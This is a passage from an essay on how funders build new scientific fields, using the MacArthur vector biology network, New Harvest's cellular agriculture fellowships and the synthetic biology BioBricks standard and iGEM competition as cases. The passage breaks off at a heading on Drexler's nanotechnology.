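MacArthur spent $1.2 million a year on eight laboratories for ten years, or $12 million in all. That averages $150,000 a year for each laboratory, the same figure that Rockefeller's trustees had chosen in 1977, though inflation had halved its value by 1990. The sum was enough to supplement a laboratory's other grants, but not to replace them. Beaty and colleagues describe the working arrangements in detail:

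1. The laboratory leaders met in Chicago in November 1989, shortly before the board's final vote, and agreed on five technical goals.
2. Each laboratory could spend its grant as it liked within broad limits, and did not need permission to try an unusual approach.
3. The leaders then met about three times a year. They presented unpublished results, discussed what was holding them up and decided what to do next.
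4. When a technical problem held up progress, the network called a workshop of 30 to 40 people for two or three days. Each workshop dealt with a single topic, such as how to insert genes into mosquitoes, and the guests included outsiders who had faced similar problems in other fields.
5. Between meetings, the laboratories exchanged data, insects, draft papers and visitors.

The workshops are the cleverest part of this design. A laboratory new to mosquitoes could easily spend a year on a problem that fruit-fly geneticists solved long ago, and two days with the right guest may save most of that time. So the network probably made switching to mosquitoes easier in a way that a larger grant to a single laboratory would not have.

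The network depended on its members being willing to show unfinished work to possible rivals. Prager and his co-authors think it helped that many members came from entomology and fruit-fly genetics, where sharing was already customary. The members had also begun working together months before the grants arrived, and the foundation looked for people with a record of collaboration. The same rules might achieve much less in a subject where laboratories compete for patents.

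MacArthur kept the paperwork light. One administrator at the foundation handled the network's logistics, and each laboratory named someone to deal with its share.

Training started almost immediately, with a two-week course on the biology of disease vectors in 1990. Only members of the network's laboratories attended the first course, which let them test the curriculum and get to know one another. Later courses admitted about 35 students a year from around the world and had about 25 teachers. By 2009, 558 students from 67 countries had taken the course. Teachers turned the syllabus into a textbook, *The Biology of Disease Vectors*, which a university press published in 1996. The network gave it free to students and to institutions in affected countries. Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, published a new edition in 2005.

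NIH programme officers and successive directors of the World Health Organization's tropical disease programme also took part in the network's planning from early on, and coordinated some of their funding with MacArthur's. Two of the eight laboratories belonged to the US government, Miller's at the NIH and another at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that later moved to the University of Notre Dame. When the time came to ask the NIH for more support, its staff already knew the subject and the people in it.

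### Transgenic mosquitoes and the malaria mosquito's genome

The network's boldest goal was to alter mosquitoes so that they could not spread disease. Biologists had been inserting genes into fruit flies since 1982 using transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move into a chromosome and carry another gene along. To do the same in mosquitoes, they needed an element that worked in those species and a marker gene to show which insects had taken up the new DNA.

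In January 1991 MacArthur, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the University of Arizona brought molecular biologists together with field scientists and public health experts in Tucson. The participants agreed that altering mosquitoes to control malaria was a real possibility and not "an impossible dream". The WHO then drew up a 20-year plan to develop mosquitoes that could not carry malaria, beginning with genome maps, marker genes and transposable elements. The network's leaders made their own plan in Crete in 1994. In 1998 James and Frank Collins, another network leader, reported inserting genes into *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue. One of the transposable elements they used came from the housefly.

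The results for all five goals, as Beaty and colleagues report them, were as follows.

| Goal in 1989 | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Study vectors through their whole genomes | Genetic maps in the 1990s, and the full sequence of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* in 2002 |
| Insert genes into vectors | *Aedes aegypti* in 1998, followed by two malaria mosquitoes in 2000 and 2001 |
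| Describe the insect immune system | Genes that become active during malaria infection, and evidence that immunity affects which insects pass on a parasite |
| Explain why some insects transmit a disease and others do not | Locations of genes linked to resistance to malaria parasites and dengue virus |
| Block transmission | Laboratory mosquitoes with engineered resistance to dengue in 1996 and to a malaria parasite in 2002 |

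This is a strong record for $12 million, although the last goal got only as far as laboratory demonstrations. The network also doesn't deserve sole credit for every achievement, and the genome is the clearest example. Miller, Collins and Kafatos discussed sequencing *Anopheles gambiae* at the 1997 course in Mali, and the network later shared the cost of a pilot project with the NIH and the WHO. But French researchers had made independent plans, and the company Celera and the French centre Genoscope did the final sequencing with money from the NIH and the French government. Even without the network, the mosquito's genome would almost certainly have followed the fruit fly's before long, because malaria made it such an obvious choice.

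The field also showed several signs that it would last. The NIH set up a dedicated review panel for vector biology, and the number of NIH grants in the field rose from about 50 to more than 120 between 1990 and 2000. The budget of the main NIH institute involved doubled over the same period, so some increase was likely anyway. In the years before 2009, former students of the course filled most of the new US university and government posts in vector biology. Almost all the trainees in the network's laboratories later started their own vector laboratories.

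Prager and seven scientists, most of them leaders of the network's laboratories, wrote the account that contains these figures, and they seem pleased with what they did. Their count of papers on vectors in leading journals, which rises from fewer than 20 a year before 1990 to between 150 and 200, is certainly too flattering, because one of the journals, *Insect Molecular Biology*, was itself a product of the boom. The review panel is better evidence because the network could not create it. Estimating how much of the growth in grants would have happened without MacArthur is harder and requires a comparison with similar subjects.

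### Who was left out

Both networks gave most of their money to laboratories in rich countries. Weisz and Tousignant (2019), in *International-Health Research and the Emergence of Global Health*, compare Warren's programme with those of the Clark Foundation and the WHO. All three funders hoped that advanced science would help to control tropical diseases, but only the WHO emphasised research capacity in the countries where people suffered from them. The WHO programme spent 20 to 25 percent of its budget on that capacity, mostly on training. Its contributions had reached around $25 million a year by 1980, so this spending was probably $5 million or more a year, almost three times what Rockefeller had planned to spend on its whole network.

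Few malaria researchers worked in the former African colonies at independence. The WHO's spending seems to have helped change this, and *The Global Health System* gives the WHO programme a key role. But Webel argues in *Parasites and priorities* that advocates for neglected diseases often repeated an old pattern of putting American and European institutions first, even though they wanted to serve the needs of affected countries.

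The membership lists support Webel. Only one of the first ten Rockefeller units, in Cairo, was in a developing country. The Foundation gave it a first grant of $60,000 and expected it to serve as a base for the other units' field programmes. Laboratories in Mexico City and Bangkok later took part in the network's work. MacArthur's vector network had no laboratory in a country with widespread malaria. All eight were in the United States, though Kafatos's group also worked in Crete. Miller's list of Warren's scientific heirs also consists mostly of people at Oxford, Melbourne and Stockholm, or in Oxford's overseas programmes.

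Warren's trustees had made this choice knowingly. The Rockefeller Foundation thought the WHO was handicapped by having to distribute money "politically and geographically" rather than by scientific quality alone. The foundation wanted a group of excellent laboratories that would attract the brightest students, and it required those in rich countries to form links with medical schools or laboratories in poorer ones. The practical case for funding established laboratories is that a grant of $150,000 a year can add a parasite group to a flourishing department at Harvard, but it can't pay for the buildings, equipment and permanent staff that such a group needs. A small funder that insisted on new laboratories might have built only one or two.

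Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that the limited budget also disappointed some scientists in rich countries who were already working on vectors and did not get a place. They argue that everyone eventually benefited as the field grew. That may be true, but people in the network can say it more easily than those left out. A funder that pays famous newcomers and passes over people who have studied a subject for years should expect some resentment, and it risks losing those people's knowledge of the insects in the wild.

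The vector course did more for affected countries than the laboratory grants did. From 1994 it was taught abroad, in countries including Mali, Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, and money from the WHO, the NIH and others helped students and teachers from developing countries to attend. This was far cheaper than supporting laboratories there. But a student from Mali who had learned to work with mosquito genes still needed a laboratory to work in, and the network's grants went to laboratories elsewhere.

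## Paying for the first students

MacArthur's vector network gave each laboratory $150,000 a year, which is more than many small funders can afford. A cheaper way to bring a new subject into a university is to pay for one student in somebody else's laboratory. This suits a subject that no department covers, because a student can start working on it before anyone has created a post or a course.

New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports cellular agriculture, began paying for students in 2015. By April 2022 it had made 46 grants, worth just over $3.2 million in total, to 31 universities, according to New Harvest's *Convincing the world to take cultured meat seriously*. The average grant was about $70,000. Staff and other programme costs came to about another $3 million. Less than two months later, New Harvest announced that it would run out of money by the end of October.

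### A subject that nobody paid for

Growing meat from cells depends on tissue engineering, which medical researchers use to grow replacement human tissue. Isha Datar, New Harvest's executive director, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Isha Datar* (2015) that medical and food agencies did not fund this work because neither tissue engineering nor food science took responsibility for it. Tissue engineers relied on medical grants, which they could not spend on food. Food science departments had meat experts who did not know how to culture cells.

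Datar knew of tissue engineers who were quietly using medical grants for food research. This was improper, but it was good evidence that their interest was real, since nobody had yet offered them money to work on food.

New Harvest had already tried several cheaper approaches. Jason Matheny founded it in 2004 and ran it in his spare time for nine years. He helped persuade the Dutch government to spend about €2 million on cultured meat between 2005 and 2009. In 2011 he and a colleague in Norway brought researchers together in an international consortium. The consortium needed a lot of money but had no system for raising it, and many of the people who came had only a passing interest and did not continue. Press coverage hadn't helped either. Datar thought it made the scientific community seem larger than it was.

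Matheny hired Datar as New Harvest's first employee in January 2013, on a salary of $30,000. Datar was impatient for real experiments, and thought the quickest way to get them was to start companies and raise venture capital. She helped found Perfect Day, which makes milk proteins without cows, and the EVERY Company, which does the same for egg whites, and she gave New Harvest her founder's shares in both. Investors were soon backing many similar companies, so she turned to open university research, which they were neglecting.

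### Fellowships, small grants and a name

New Harvest's fellowship began in 2015 with one student, Abi Glencross. Some people had advised against it, saying New Harvest lacked the reserves to support expensive laboratory science. New Harvest expected fellows to produce the data and expertise that researchers need to win large government grants. Other programmes followed, and New Harvest lists five in all.

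| Programme | Years | What it paid for | Number funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | From 2015 (closed to new applicants since 2021) | Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, usually for several years | 28 |
| Seed grant | 2017–2021 | $5,000 for a student's first project, lasting three to six months | 15 |
| Dissertation award | 2020–2025 | $10,000 for a final-year doctoral student who had discovered the subject late | 5 |
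| Cellular Agriculture Science Engine | 2023–2025 | New ideas that needed a quick start | 10 |
| DERISC fellowship | From 2025 | Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers linking cellular agriculture to farming on the Canadian prairies | 8 |

The original fellowship cost by far the most per person. According to Research Professional News's *Early-career researchers interested in cellular agriculture should get this funder on their radar*, it offered up to $40,000 a year for a doctoral student and $55,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, for one to three years, with at most six awards a year.

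The smaller grants reached people the fellowship would have missed. A $5,000 grant lets an undergraduate find out whether the subject appeals to them, and the funder loses little if it doesn't. The dissertation award looks like good value because somebody else has already paid for most of the student's training, though five awards are too few to show whether $10,000 changes anyone's career.

The small, fast grants began with an experiment in January 2022, when New Harvest and two partners offered $50,000 for several projects to share. New Harvest and the actor Robert Downey Jr.'s FootPrint Coalition gave each chosen researcher some initial money. The researcher had to raise the rest from the public and received none of the public's donations if the total fell short. The Science Engine followed in 2023.

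New Harvest's cheapest contribution was the name "cellular agriculture", which came out of a Facebook discussion in March 2015 and covered milk and eggs as well as meat. The following year, New Harvest held the first conference on the subject, in San Francisco. New Harvest claims in *Program 1* (2021), an account it gave to a charity evaluator, that this conference "effectively established the field".

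New Harvest can more plausibly claim to have helped build the academic side of the cultured meat field than to have started the field. By Snodin and Kinniment's dates, the field was already self-sustaining two years before the first fellowship, but there was still little university research. In 2015, the first American academic laboratory dedicated to cultured meat had room for four scientists and had hired one.

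### How a student brings in a laboratory

Students had to apply to New Harvest jointly with a supervisor. Their proposal included a budget, a timeline and objectives. New Harvest's staff reviewed it first, then two outside reviewers did, and the applicant could then revise it. New Harvest paid the student's living costs, fees and research expenses as needed, and the supervisor provided the laboratory, equipment and university affiliation.

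Accepting a student who came with funding was a small commitment for a professor. Someone who would never give up a medical specialty to work on meat might well take on a funded student who wants to study it. The laboratory loses little if the project fails, and a success gives the professor early results for a larger grant application and an experienced student who can train the next one.

Fellows could be lonely, since they were often the only people in their laboratories working on food. New Harvest held weekly online meetings where fellows reported progress and asked for help, and in 2017 it also brought them together in person twice a year. These meetings let a very small staff monitor the research. In 2017 New Harvest stopped funding one of its four fellows' projects.

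New Harvest had also considered building its own cultured beef laboratory, and had raised money for it. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Isha Datar and Erin Kim of New Harvest* (2017), Datar and a colleague explained why they dropped the plan. Equipment costs kept growing, and too much depended on one researcher. They also had no good plan for keeping the laboratory open after the first year's funding ended, whereas a university laboratory stays open when a single grant ends.

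By mid-2021 New Harvest had been the first funder of cellular agriculture research in 23 laboratories. The University of California, Davis, shows how much can follow from two students, and how hard it is to divide the credit. Protein Report's *UC Davis Sets Its Sights on the Main Course* (2021) gives the order of events:

1. In 2018 David Block, a chemical engineer who chairs the university's winemaking department, heard a talk by the Good Food Institute, a larger nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat.
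2. Around the same time two of his doctoral students, Ted O'Neill and Zach Cosenza, told him they wanted to work on growth media, the nutrient broth that feeds the cells.
3. The students won two New Harvest grants in 2019.
4. Late that year the university set up a Cultivated Meat Consortium of 30 researchers.
5. In 2020 the National Science Foundation awarded Block's team up to $3.55 million over five years.

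The NSF money came from a programme that invited solutions to pressing social problems and wasn't specific to meat, so Block didn't have to wait for an agency to take an interest in the subject. The students had also helped connect professors. In 2020, O'Neill and Cosenza published a review of cheaper growth media with Block and Keith Baar, a muscle physiologist who went on to co-lead the NSF project.

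New Harvest quotes Kara Leong, then a fundraiser in the university's research office, as saying that without New Harvest's first two students UC Davis "may never have started" the consortium. As a fundraiser, Leong had good reason to be generous to donors. In its own announcement, UC Davis says the consortium followed conversations with the Good Food Institute and several companies, and mentions New Harvest only as an earlier source of support, mainly for students. UC Davis also says its biotechnology programme had been talking to cultivated meat companies since 2015.

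New Harvest probably paid for some of the first research while others helped persuade the university to organise around it. The students were interested before they had a grant, and Block received money from the Good Food Institute in early 2020, so they might have found another funder within a year. In January 2024 the university made the consortium part of a broader centre that also covers proteins from plants and fungi.

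Cellular agriculture grew faster at Tufts University, where New Harvest funded the first doctoral student in 2016. Five years later, David Kaplan's research group had eight graduate students, two postdoctoral researchers, 11 undergraduates and five sources of funding besides New Harvest. It soon won a large federal grant.

### Where the fellows went

New Harvest reports 74 students supported and 74 peer-reviewed publications. Its five programmes made only 66 awards, ten of them for projects, so the student count must include some it helped in other ways.

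The papers came slowly. New Harvest's grantees had published 24 by mid-2021, 19 of them in the previous 18 months. A donor who reviewed the programme at the end of 2019 would have found about five papers after more than four years. Most of the 74 papers came out after New Harvest stopped accepting new fellows. Fellows also taught, and three of them developed the first cellular agriculture course at Tufts in 2020.

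New Harvest doesn't seem to have published a full count of where its fellows went, but many evidently joined or started companies. By 2021, former grantees had founded four companies, and one grantee, Jess Krieger, was on her second. In New Harvest's *Rethinking our grant programs*, Datar describes grantees becoming founders and scientific leaders at companies, and says that New Harvest built the field by "empowering industry leaders". Others work somewhere between industry and academia. Andrew Stout, who earned his doctorate in Kaplan's laboratory, became director of science at Tufts University's laboratory for turning this research into products.

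New Harvest always expected some of this. In 2017 Datar and Kim said that graduating fellows would be among the best people in the world for new companies to hire. But fellows who leave for companies rarely train successors, and a fellowship doesn't create a university post for its holder to move into. The supervisors may be the longer-lasting gain, because professors like Block and Kaplan already had permanent posts and could keep taking students after the first fellows left.

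### Five months of money

New Harvest had begun to change direction well before its financial crisis. In late 2020 it replaced its mission, "to build the field of cellular agriculture", with a new one, to "maximize the positive impact of cellular agriculture on the world". New Harvest's *We Changed Our Mission, Here's Why* argues that a new technology does not automatically do good. Around the end of 2021 it closed the fellowship, seed grant and dissertation award to new applicants, but promised to support existing grantees until their grants ended. Datar wanted stricter rules on open access and more room for projects outside the laboratory.

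Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason for either decision. New Harvest had 507 donors in 2021 and met its $2.5 million fundraising target, its most ambitious so far, according to *Our 2021 Annual Report* (2022).

On 1 June 2022 Datar told supporters that New Harvest was running out of money. New Harvest's *Emergency town hall* (2022) reports that the organization had $1,056,228 in the bank, was spending $201,209 a month, and would have nothing left after 31 October. Datar called an open meeting for 10 June, at the end of New Harvest's conference in Brooklyn. *Facing Budget Shortfall, New Harvest Seeks New Growth Model* (Southard, 2022) reports that the meeting was meant for brainstorming but at times resembled an auction. The meeting raised $1.3 million.

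This let New Harvest keep operating for at least another year, but the organization still lost three staff and cut its spending to $118,500 a month. In its July update, New Harvest (2022) said it had kept "the vast majority" of its research grants, which suggests that a few were cut despite the earlier promise.

Datar later explained the crisis in a letter to New Harvest's supporters. The organisation had grown fast for three years on pandemic stimulus money and a rising grant from Avina Stiftung, a Swiss foundation. Then the markets fell, and many donors gave less because their gifts depended on their investments. She also blamed investors for not giving. In *What investors forget*, Datar (2022) wrote that venture capitalists had put more than $2 billion into cellular agriculture in eight years, while New Harvest had received less than 0.5 percent of the money in the field. No institutional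 fund had given anything.

Her explanation is convincing but incomplete, because New Harvest had also come to depend on very few backers. In 2017 Datar and Kim counted its independence from any single large funder as a strength. Research Professional News later described it as relying mainly on two foundations, Avina Stiftung and the Shuttleworth Foundation, alongside about 700 individual donors. If either foundation stopped its funding, the small donors couldn't make up the difference.

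New Harvest did own shares in Perfect Day and the EVERY Company that could serve as a reserve. On paper, they had become worth more than its largest donation. It began selling them to get through the crisis, at what Datar called a terrible time. Start-up shares are a poor reserve for a charity whose donors are investors, because the shares tend to lose value in the same slump that makes those donors cautious.

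New Harvest now relies more on governments. In New Harvest's *“Cellular Agriculture” turns 10* (2025), Datar says the change has been working, with public grants from the United States, the European Union and Canada. One Canadian project, partly funded by the federal government, supports the eight DERISC fellows (four doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers). New Harvest also works with companies and regulators on the safety of cultured meat. Its original fellowship remains closed, and donations are still unreliable. In *We're Not Giving Up* (2024), an appeal from the day before her email, Datar hoped to raise $310,000, but New Harvest did not come close.

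### Three-year students and one-year donations

In 2017 Datar and Kim said that New Harvest could expand the fellowship when it had money and contract it when it didn't. It could do that with new awards, but a student halfway through a doctorate still needs an income. New Harvest was funding about 25 researchers when the crisis came. If all of them had been doctoral fellows on the maximum award, they would have cost $1 million a year, nearly everything New Harvest had in the bank. Some had smaller grants, so the real figure was probably lower, but the same money also had to cover staff and all other expenses.

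The safest rule is to award a fellowship only when the money for its full term is in the bank or covered by a signed pledge. A three-year doctoral fellowship at the maximum rate costs $120,000, so New Harvest's balance in June 2022 would have covered eight, with less than $100,000 left for everything else. Under this rule, the fellowship program would have grown more slowly and reached fewer laboratories.

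A funder that followed the rule from the beginning might never start, and New Harvest was probably right to ignore the advice it received in 2015. If a funder with one or two students runs short of money, it only has to find another $40,000 or $80,000, perhaps from a loyal donor or the supervisor's other grants. It can't do that for 25 students, so it should become more cautious as the programme grows.

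A funder can also reduce the risk by paying only for the last year of a doctorate, or by asking the university to agree in advance to support the student if the funder can't. A temporary increase from one foundation is better spent on conferences, short projects and other work that can end when the money does. New Harvest got most of its grantees through because a roomful of people gave $1.3 million, and few small funders could count on that.

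## Building shared tools and standards

A funded student in a new subject also needs materials and methods, which shared tools can supply. Tropical disease researchers benefited from shared biological materials in a programme on onchocerciasis (river blindness) and from common training in the vector biology course. Early synthetic biologists went further and tried to build a field around a standard.

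Shetty, Endy and Knight (2008), in *Engineering BioBrick vectors from BioBrick parts*, describe their goal as making biology easier to engineer. Their model was electronics, where an engineer can buy components and expect them to fit together. They define a part as a natural DNA sequence with a definable function, and a standard part as one refined to meet an agreed technical standard. They hoped engineers could test parts separately, repair or replace faulty ones, and then quickly assemble many different organisms.

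Nobody knew whether this would work in living cells. The organisers of the field's student competition asked in a presentation (iGEM, 2009) whether people could build simple biological systems from interchangeable parts, or whether biology is "so complex that each case is unique".

### How a BioBrick works

Tom Knight of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the first widely used standard in 2003, according to *Developments in the Tools and Methodologies of Synthetic Biology*. A BioBrick is a length of DNA that does a particular job, such as switching on a gene, with the same short sequences at its ends as every other BioBrick. Restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs, can cut these ends. *Synthetic biology and biomass conversion* explains how the parts fit together:

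1. The front of every part has cutting sites for two enzymes, EcoRI and XbaI. The back has sites for two others, SpeI and PstI.
2. To join two parts, a biologist cuts the back of the first with SpeI and the front of the second with XbaI. These cuts leave matching ends, which stick together.
3. The join leaves a six-letter "scar" that neither enzyme recognises, so neither can cut it open again.
4. The combined piece still has the four original sites at its outer ends, so it is also a BioBrick.

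Because of the last step, a student who can join two parts can build something much larger by repeating the same procedure.

The disadvantage is that a part cannot contain any of the four sites, because the enzymes would cut it there. Each site is six letters long, so one of the four would turn up about once in every thousand letters of random DNA. Many bacterial genes are roughly that long, so designers often had to alter a gene before they could submit it. *The case for decoupling assembly and submission standards* (Alnahhas, Slater and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence that the rule burdened student teams making large new parts.

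### A competition that filled a library

The Registry of Standard Biological Parts, based at MIT, was a public catalogue and a store of DNA samples. By July 2007 it listed 4,856 entries but had physical samples for only 995, according to *Targeted Development of Registries of Biological Parts* (Peccoud, Blauvelt and colleagues, 2008). Most of the other entries were designs that nobody had yet made. The simplest entries were parts. Devices combined parts to perform a function, such as reversing a signal, and systems combined devices for a particular application.

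Students built most of this collection through the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM. The competition grew out of a month-long MIT course in 2003 where students designed systems to make cells blink. Five American teams entered the first competition the following year.

Each year the organisers sent the Registry's entire collection to every team. The teams spent the summer building a project with it, then sent back any new parts for the next year's teams to use. The organisers called this rule "Get and Give". iGEM's *Timeline* shows that the competition grew steadily.

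| Year | Teams | Countries | Parts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 2007 | 54 | 19 | 800 |
| 2010 | 128 | 26 | 1,863 |
| 2013 | 215 | 33 | 1,700 |
| 2016 | 300 | 42 | 2,449 |
| 2018 | 340 | 40 | 3,000 |

By 2024 iGEM had more than 400 teams, and its *The future of synthetic biology shines bright* (2024) reports over 4,500 people at the final event. The latest final took place in Paris in November 2026. IANS's *IIT Kharagpur wins bronze at iGEM 2026 Grand Jamboree in Paris* (2026) gives 463 teams, while Imtiaz's *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row* (2026) gives over 430.

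iGEM recruited well partly because, like New Harvest's fellowship, it asked little of a professor, who only had to supervise a few undergraduates for a summer. At the 2005 contest, MIT News' *Teams lay BioBrick foundation for genetic engineering* (2005) reports, instructors had worked all summer alongside their students. So each new team probably introduced at least one established scientist to the subject as well. The teams also did most of the work of making parts, which the organisers could never have afforded to do themselves.

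### Who paid

Synthetic biology is an awkward success story for philanthropists because the government funded it first. *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology* (Shapira, Kwon and Youtie, 2017) names four federal agencies as the key funders of the early work from 2000 to 2003: the NSF, the NIH, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research. Some foundations also contributed, but none was a true seed funder.

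The largest single payment towards the founders' programme came from the NSF, which in 2006 awarded more than $37 million to the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of universities led by the University of California, Berkeley. The plans in the NSF's award summary were much like the founders' own. SynBERC would design standard parts and devices, develop a few dependable bacteria to put them in, and share everything openly through registries. It would also train students and study the risks. According to the ERC Association's *iGEM*, MIT organised the competition with SynBERC.

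Federal spending on synthetic biology then grew quickly. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counted about $820 million between 2008 and 2014, three-fifths of it from DARPA.

Three foundations often appear in accounts of the field's early years, but they did very different things. The BioBricks Foundation, founded in 2006, promoted open access to standard parts. Despite its name, it seems to have received grants more than it made them. In 2017, for example, the Open Philanthropy Project recommended a $152,950 grant to it for biosecurity work at a conference in Singapore, according to Longterm Wiki's *BioBricks Foundation*. The grant paid for a panel discussion and a fellowship for 30 early-career scientists and policymakers.

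The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent nearly $10 million from 2005 to 2014 on the field's risks, ethics and regulation. Its grants paid for a study of how to govern synthetic genomes, research at a bioethics institute, and sessions on social questions at five international conferences. They also supported the Wilson Center project that counted the federal money. In a presentation, Sloan's programme officer, Olsiewski (2009), listed creating "a cadre of young scholars" in these subjects among the programme's aims.

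The Gates Foundation made a large grant to develop a single product, a microbe-made precursor of artemisinin, an important malaria drug. The chemical engineer Jay Keasling led the research at Berkeley and was also a leading figure in SynBERC. The project became the field's favourite success story. But Raimbault, Cointet and Joly point out in *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology* (2016) that the project used classical metabolic engineering, an established way of changing a cell's chemistry. The result made synthetic biology look useful before standard parts had delivered anything comparable. The foundation deserves credit for the project and some of the attention it brought, but the grant doesn't show that the founders' method worked.

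Apart from this one product, philanthropy contributed very little. Sloan spent about $1 million a year, and its total was little more than 1 percent of what the federal government spent over a slightly shorter period. The Sloan Foundation's history of the programme, *Synthetic Biology*, lists no grants for the Registry or iGEM. This evidence does not justify crediting a foundation with BioBricks or the growth of laboratory research.

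Sloan has a much stronger claim to importance in research on the risks, ethics, law and social effects of synthetic biology. The Wilson Center estimated that this research received less than 2 percent of the $820 million, or at most about $16 million, so Sloan was probably one of its largest funders anywhere. In 2010 President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review synthetic biology, and many of the three dozen invited speakers were Sloan grantees. A small funder can be important by paying for work that a fast-growing field needs and its main funders neglect.

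Sloan funded a report that counted federal grants for synthetic biology, but the report did not bring in those grants. DARPA's spending rose from almost nothing in 2010 to more than $100 million in 2014, and the military had plenty of its own reasons to be interested. Some of Sloan's admirers still credit the foundation with the federal money, as Philanthropy New York did in its headline about the report, *Alfred P. Sloan Foundation Funding Spurs Federal Synthetic Biology Research*.

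### Did the parts work?

The founders' plan depended on people reusing one another's parts. To test whether they did, Peccoud and colleagues counted how often each of the 995 entries with physical samples appeared inside another entry. They found that 502 never did, and 369 more appeared in only one or two others. The most frequently reused part, a sequence that marks the end of a gene, appeared in 70.

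Some of this lack of reuse is unsurprising, because nobody expects to reuse a finished project or a half-built one. But the simplest entries, those that contained no others, were reused no more often. Of these 299 entries, 154 had never appeared in anything else.

A fairer excuse is that the collection was new. Teams had submitted about 724 parts in 2006 and only 175 in the two years before, so many entries had probably been available for less than a year. But years later, the letter *Standards not that standard*, which drew on the work of an iGEM team from Valencia, still described "surprisingly limited reuse" by competitors.

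Peccoud and colleagues also checked whether the DNA matched its description. They tried to sequence the samples that iGEM had sent to teams in May 2007, and got complete readings for 354 that had a published sequence to compare against. They confirmed the sequence of 162 of these, or 46 percent.

The other 54 percent were not necessarily faulty, since the test was strict and in some cases the DNA may have been right and the catalogue wrong. But either kind of error could waste several weeks of a student's summer project.

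Neither test shows how many parts worked as described inside a cell, which mattered most. The Registry let users report whether a part worked, but Peccoud and colleagues had only a partial copy of the database and couldn't analyse those reports.

Defenders of the Registry answer that it learned from its mistakes. *The PLOS ONE Synthetic Biology Collection* says the sequencing results led to new checks on submissions, and argues that these greatly improved overall quality. This is plausible, though repeating the test on later samples would have been better evidence. iGEM also began a series of studies in which laboratories in many countries compared measurements, and 218 teams took part in the fourth. Its recent DNA collections come from a partnership with the company Asimov. According to iGEM, the partnership brings stricter manufacturing and quality checks.

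The Registry's deeper problem was that it accepted almost anything. A few basic parts can produce an endless number of combinations, and somebody has to document and check each one. Peccoud and colleagues called this growth economically unsustainable and suggested concentrating on basic parts that many people could use.

A funder who wants to copy the Registry should probably pay for fewer parts and more testing. Students will happily spend a summer inventing new parts, but few will volunteer to test the ones last year's students made. Testing is also the work least likely to attract other money, because it is dull and produces few papers.

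### A field that outgrew its standard

Cheaper DNA synthesis later removed much of the need for BioBricks, because laboratories could order a whole sequence from a company instead of assembling it from stored pieces. Other groups had designed competing standards, such as BglBricks, which used different enzymes, and iBrick, which used enzymes whose long target sequences rarely occur in nature. By 2019 iGEM officially supported a second assembly method, and teams had stopped sending physical samples to the Registry because iGEM's partners could synthesise the DNA. The catalogue still exists and documents more than 20,000 parts.

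The field kept growing, from an average of about 170 papers a year between 2000 and 2005 to well over 1,200 in 2015, according to Shapira and colleagues. The figures depend heavily on what counts as synthetic biology. When they applied four published definitions to the same database for 2000 to 2015, the narrowest matched 2,384 articles. *From a word to a world* (Hu and Rousseau, 2015) had the broadest definition, which matched 18,174, mainly because it included older subjects such as protein engineering.

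Raimbault and colleagues think the loose definition was useful. They describe synthetic biology as an umbrella term that helped scientists raise money and let established researchers relabel existing work, so some of the growth in papers was a change of name. But they also looked at who was writing the papers, a measure that is harder to inflate. The share of authors who were new to the field fell from 89 percent in 2004 to 70 percent in 2014, so more people were staying. By 2015, the largest group of authors connected through shared papers had grown to 51 percent of all authors, still well below the roughly 80 percent that is normal in the life sciences. Raimbault and colleagues conclude that the field had been stabilising since 2010.

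They also found that the BioBrick approach was central to the field, even though few people reused most of the parts. The approach supplied ideas and vocabulary that other researchers cited, such as genetic circuits and switches. Thirty scientists had helped write 77 of the 100 most-cited papers, and at least nine of them belonged to SynBERC. This is weak evidence of SynBERC's influence, because the NSF had chosen it partly for bringing together many of the field's pioneers.

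Craig Venter is an exception. He was among the thirty, and his institute made the first organism with a synthetic genome, but he had no part in iGEM, SynBERC or the main conferences. Shared tools matter more to a student in a department where nobody else works on the subject than to a scientist with his own institute, who can do without them.

So the standard may have mattered more as a reason for people to work together than as a technology. It gave beginners a manageable first project and scattered laboratories a shared subject to debate. The meetings and friendships that followed did not depend on any particular enzyme. In *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners*, a newsletter from November 2026, the science writer Meredith Salisbury credits iGEM with a significant part of the field's current boom. She discloses that she has worked with some of the scientists and sponsors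 involved, and she does not say how many competitors became synthetic biologists. Her claim is plausible, but a count of former competitors who now run laboratories would be much stronger evidence. SIAT's *SynBio Challenges 2026 Brings Global Youth Together* (2026) describes a similar international student contest in China, so the idea has at least spread.

When SynBERC's NSF grant ended after ten years, its members founded the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*). SynBERC and Sloan had jointly paid for a planning exercise in 2013 and 2014, which included 110 long interviews (Engineering Biology Center, 2016). This was a sensible use of a small foundation's money, because research grants rarely pay for planning what happens after they end. The consortium later won NSF money to write a national research plan.

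In Britain, public funding for synthetic biology had passed £200 million by 2015 and covered research centres and doctoral training. But an evaluation published by UKRI (2024), the main British research funder, found that UKRI's spending on the subject fell after the first national programme ended, and that researchers feared the country would lose some of its expertise. In December 2023 the government announced £2 billion for engineering biology over ten years.

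## Dealing with the established fields next door

Established biologists could easily welcome synthetic biology because the name was loose enough to cover work they were already doing. Founders of other new fields begin by claiming that experts in a neighboring field have missed something enormous, and those experts can hinder the new field. It has no graduates of its own, so it must first recruit from an older field, whose members also judge its papers and grant applications. An official or donor who wants to know whether the new field is serious will probably ask a professor in the older one.

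Scientists who decide that a new subject doesn't belong may mark it as outside science, which sociologists call boundary work. They can do this through arguments, ridicule or the membership rules of a scientific society. Frickel and Gross expect a movement to do better when its members address concerns that scientists in neighbouring fields already have. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics did this badly.

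### Drexler's machines

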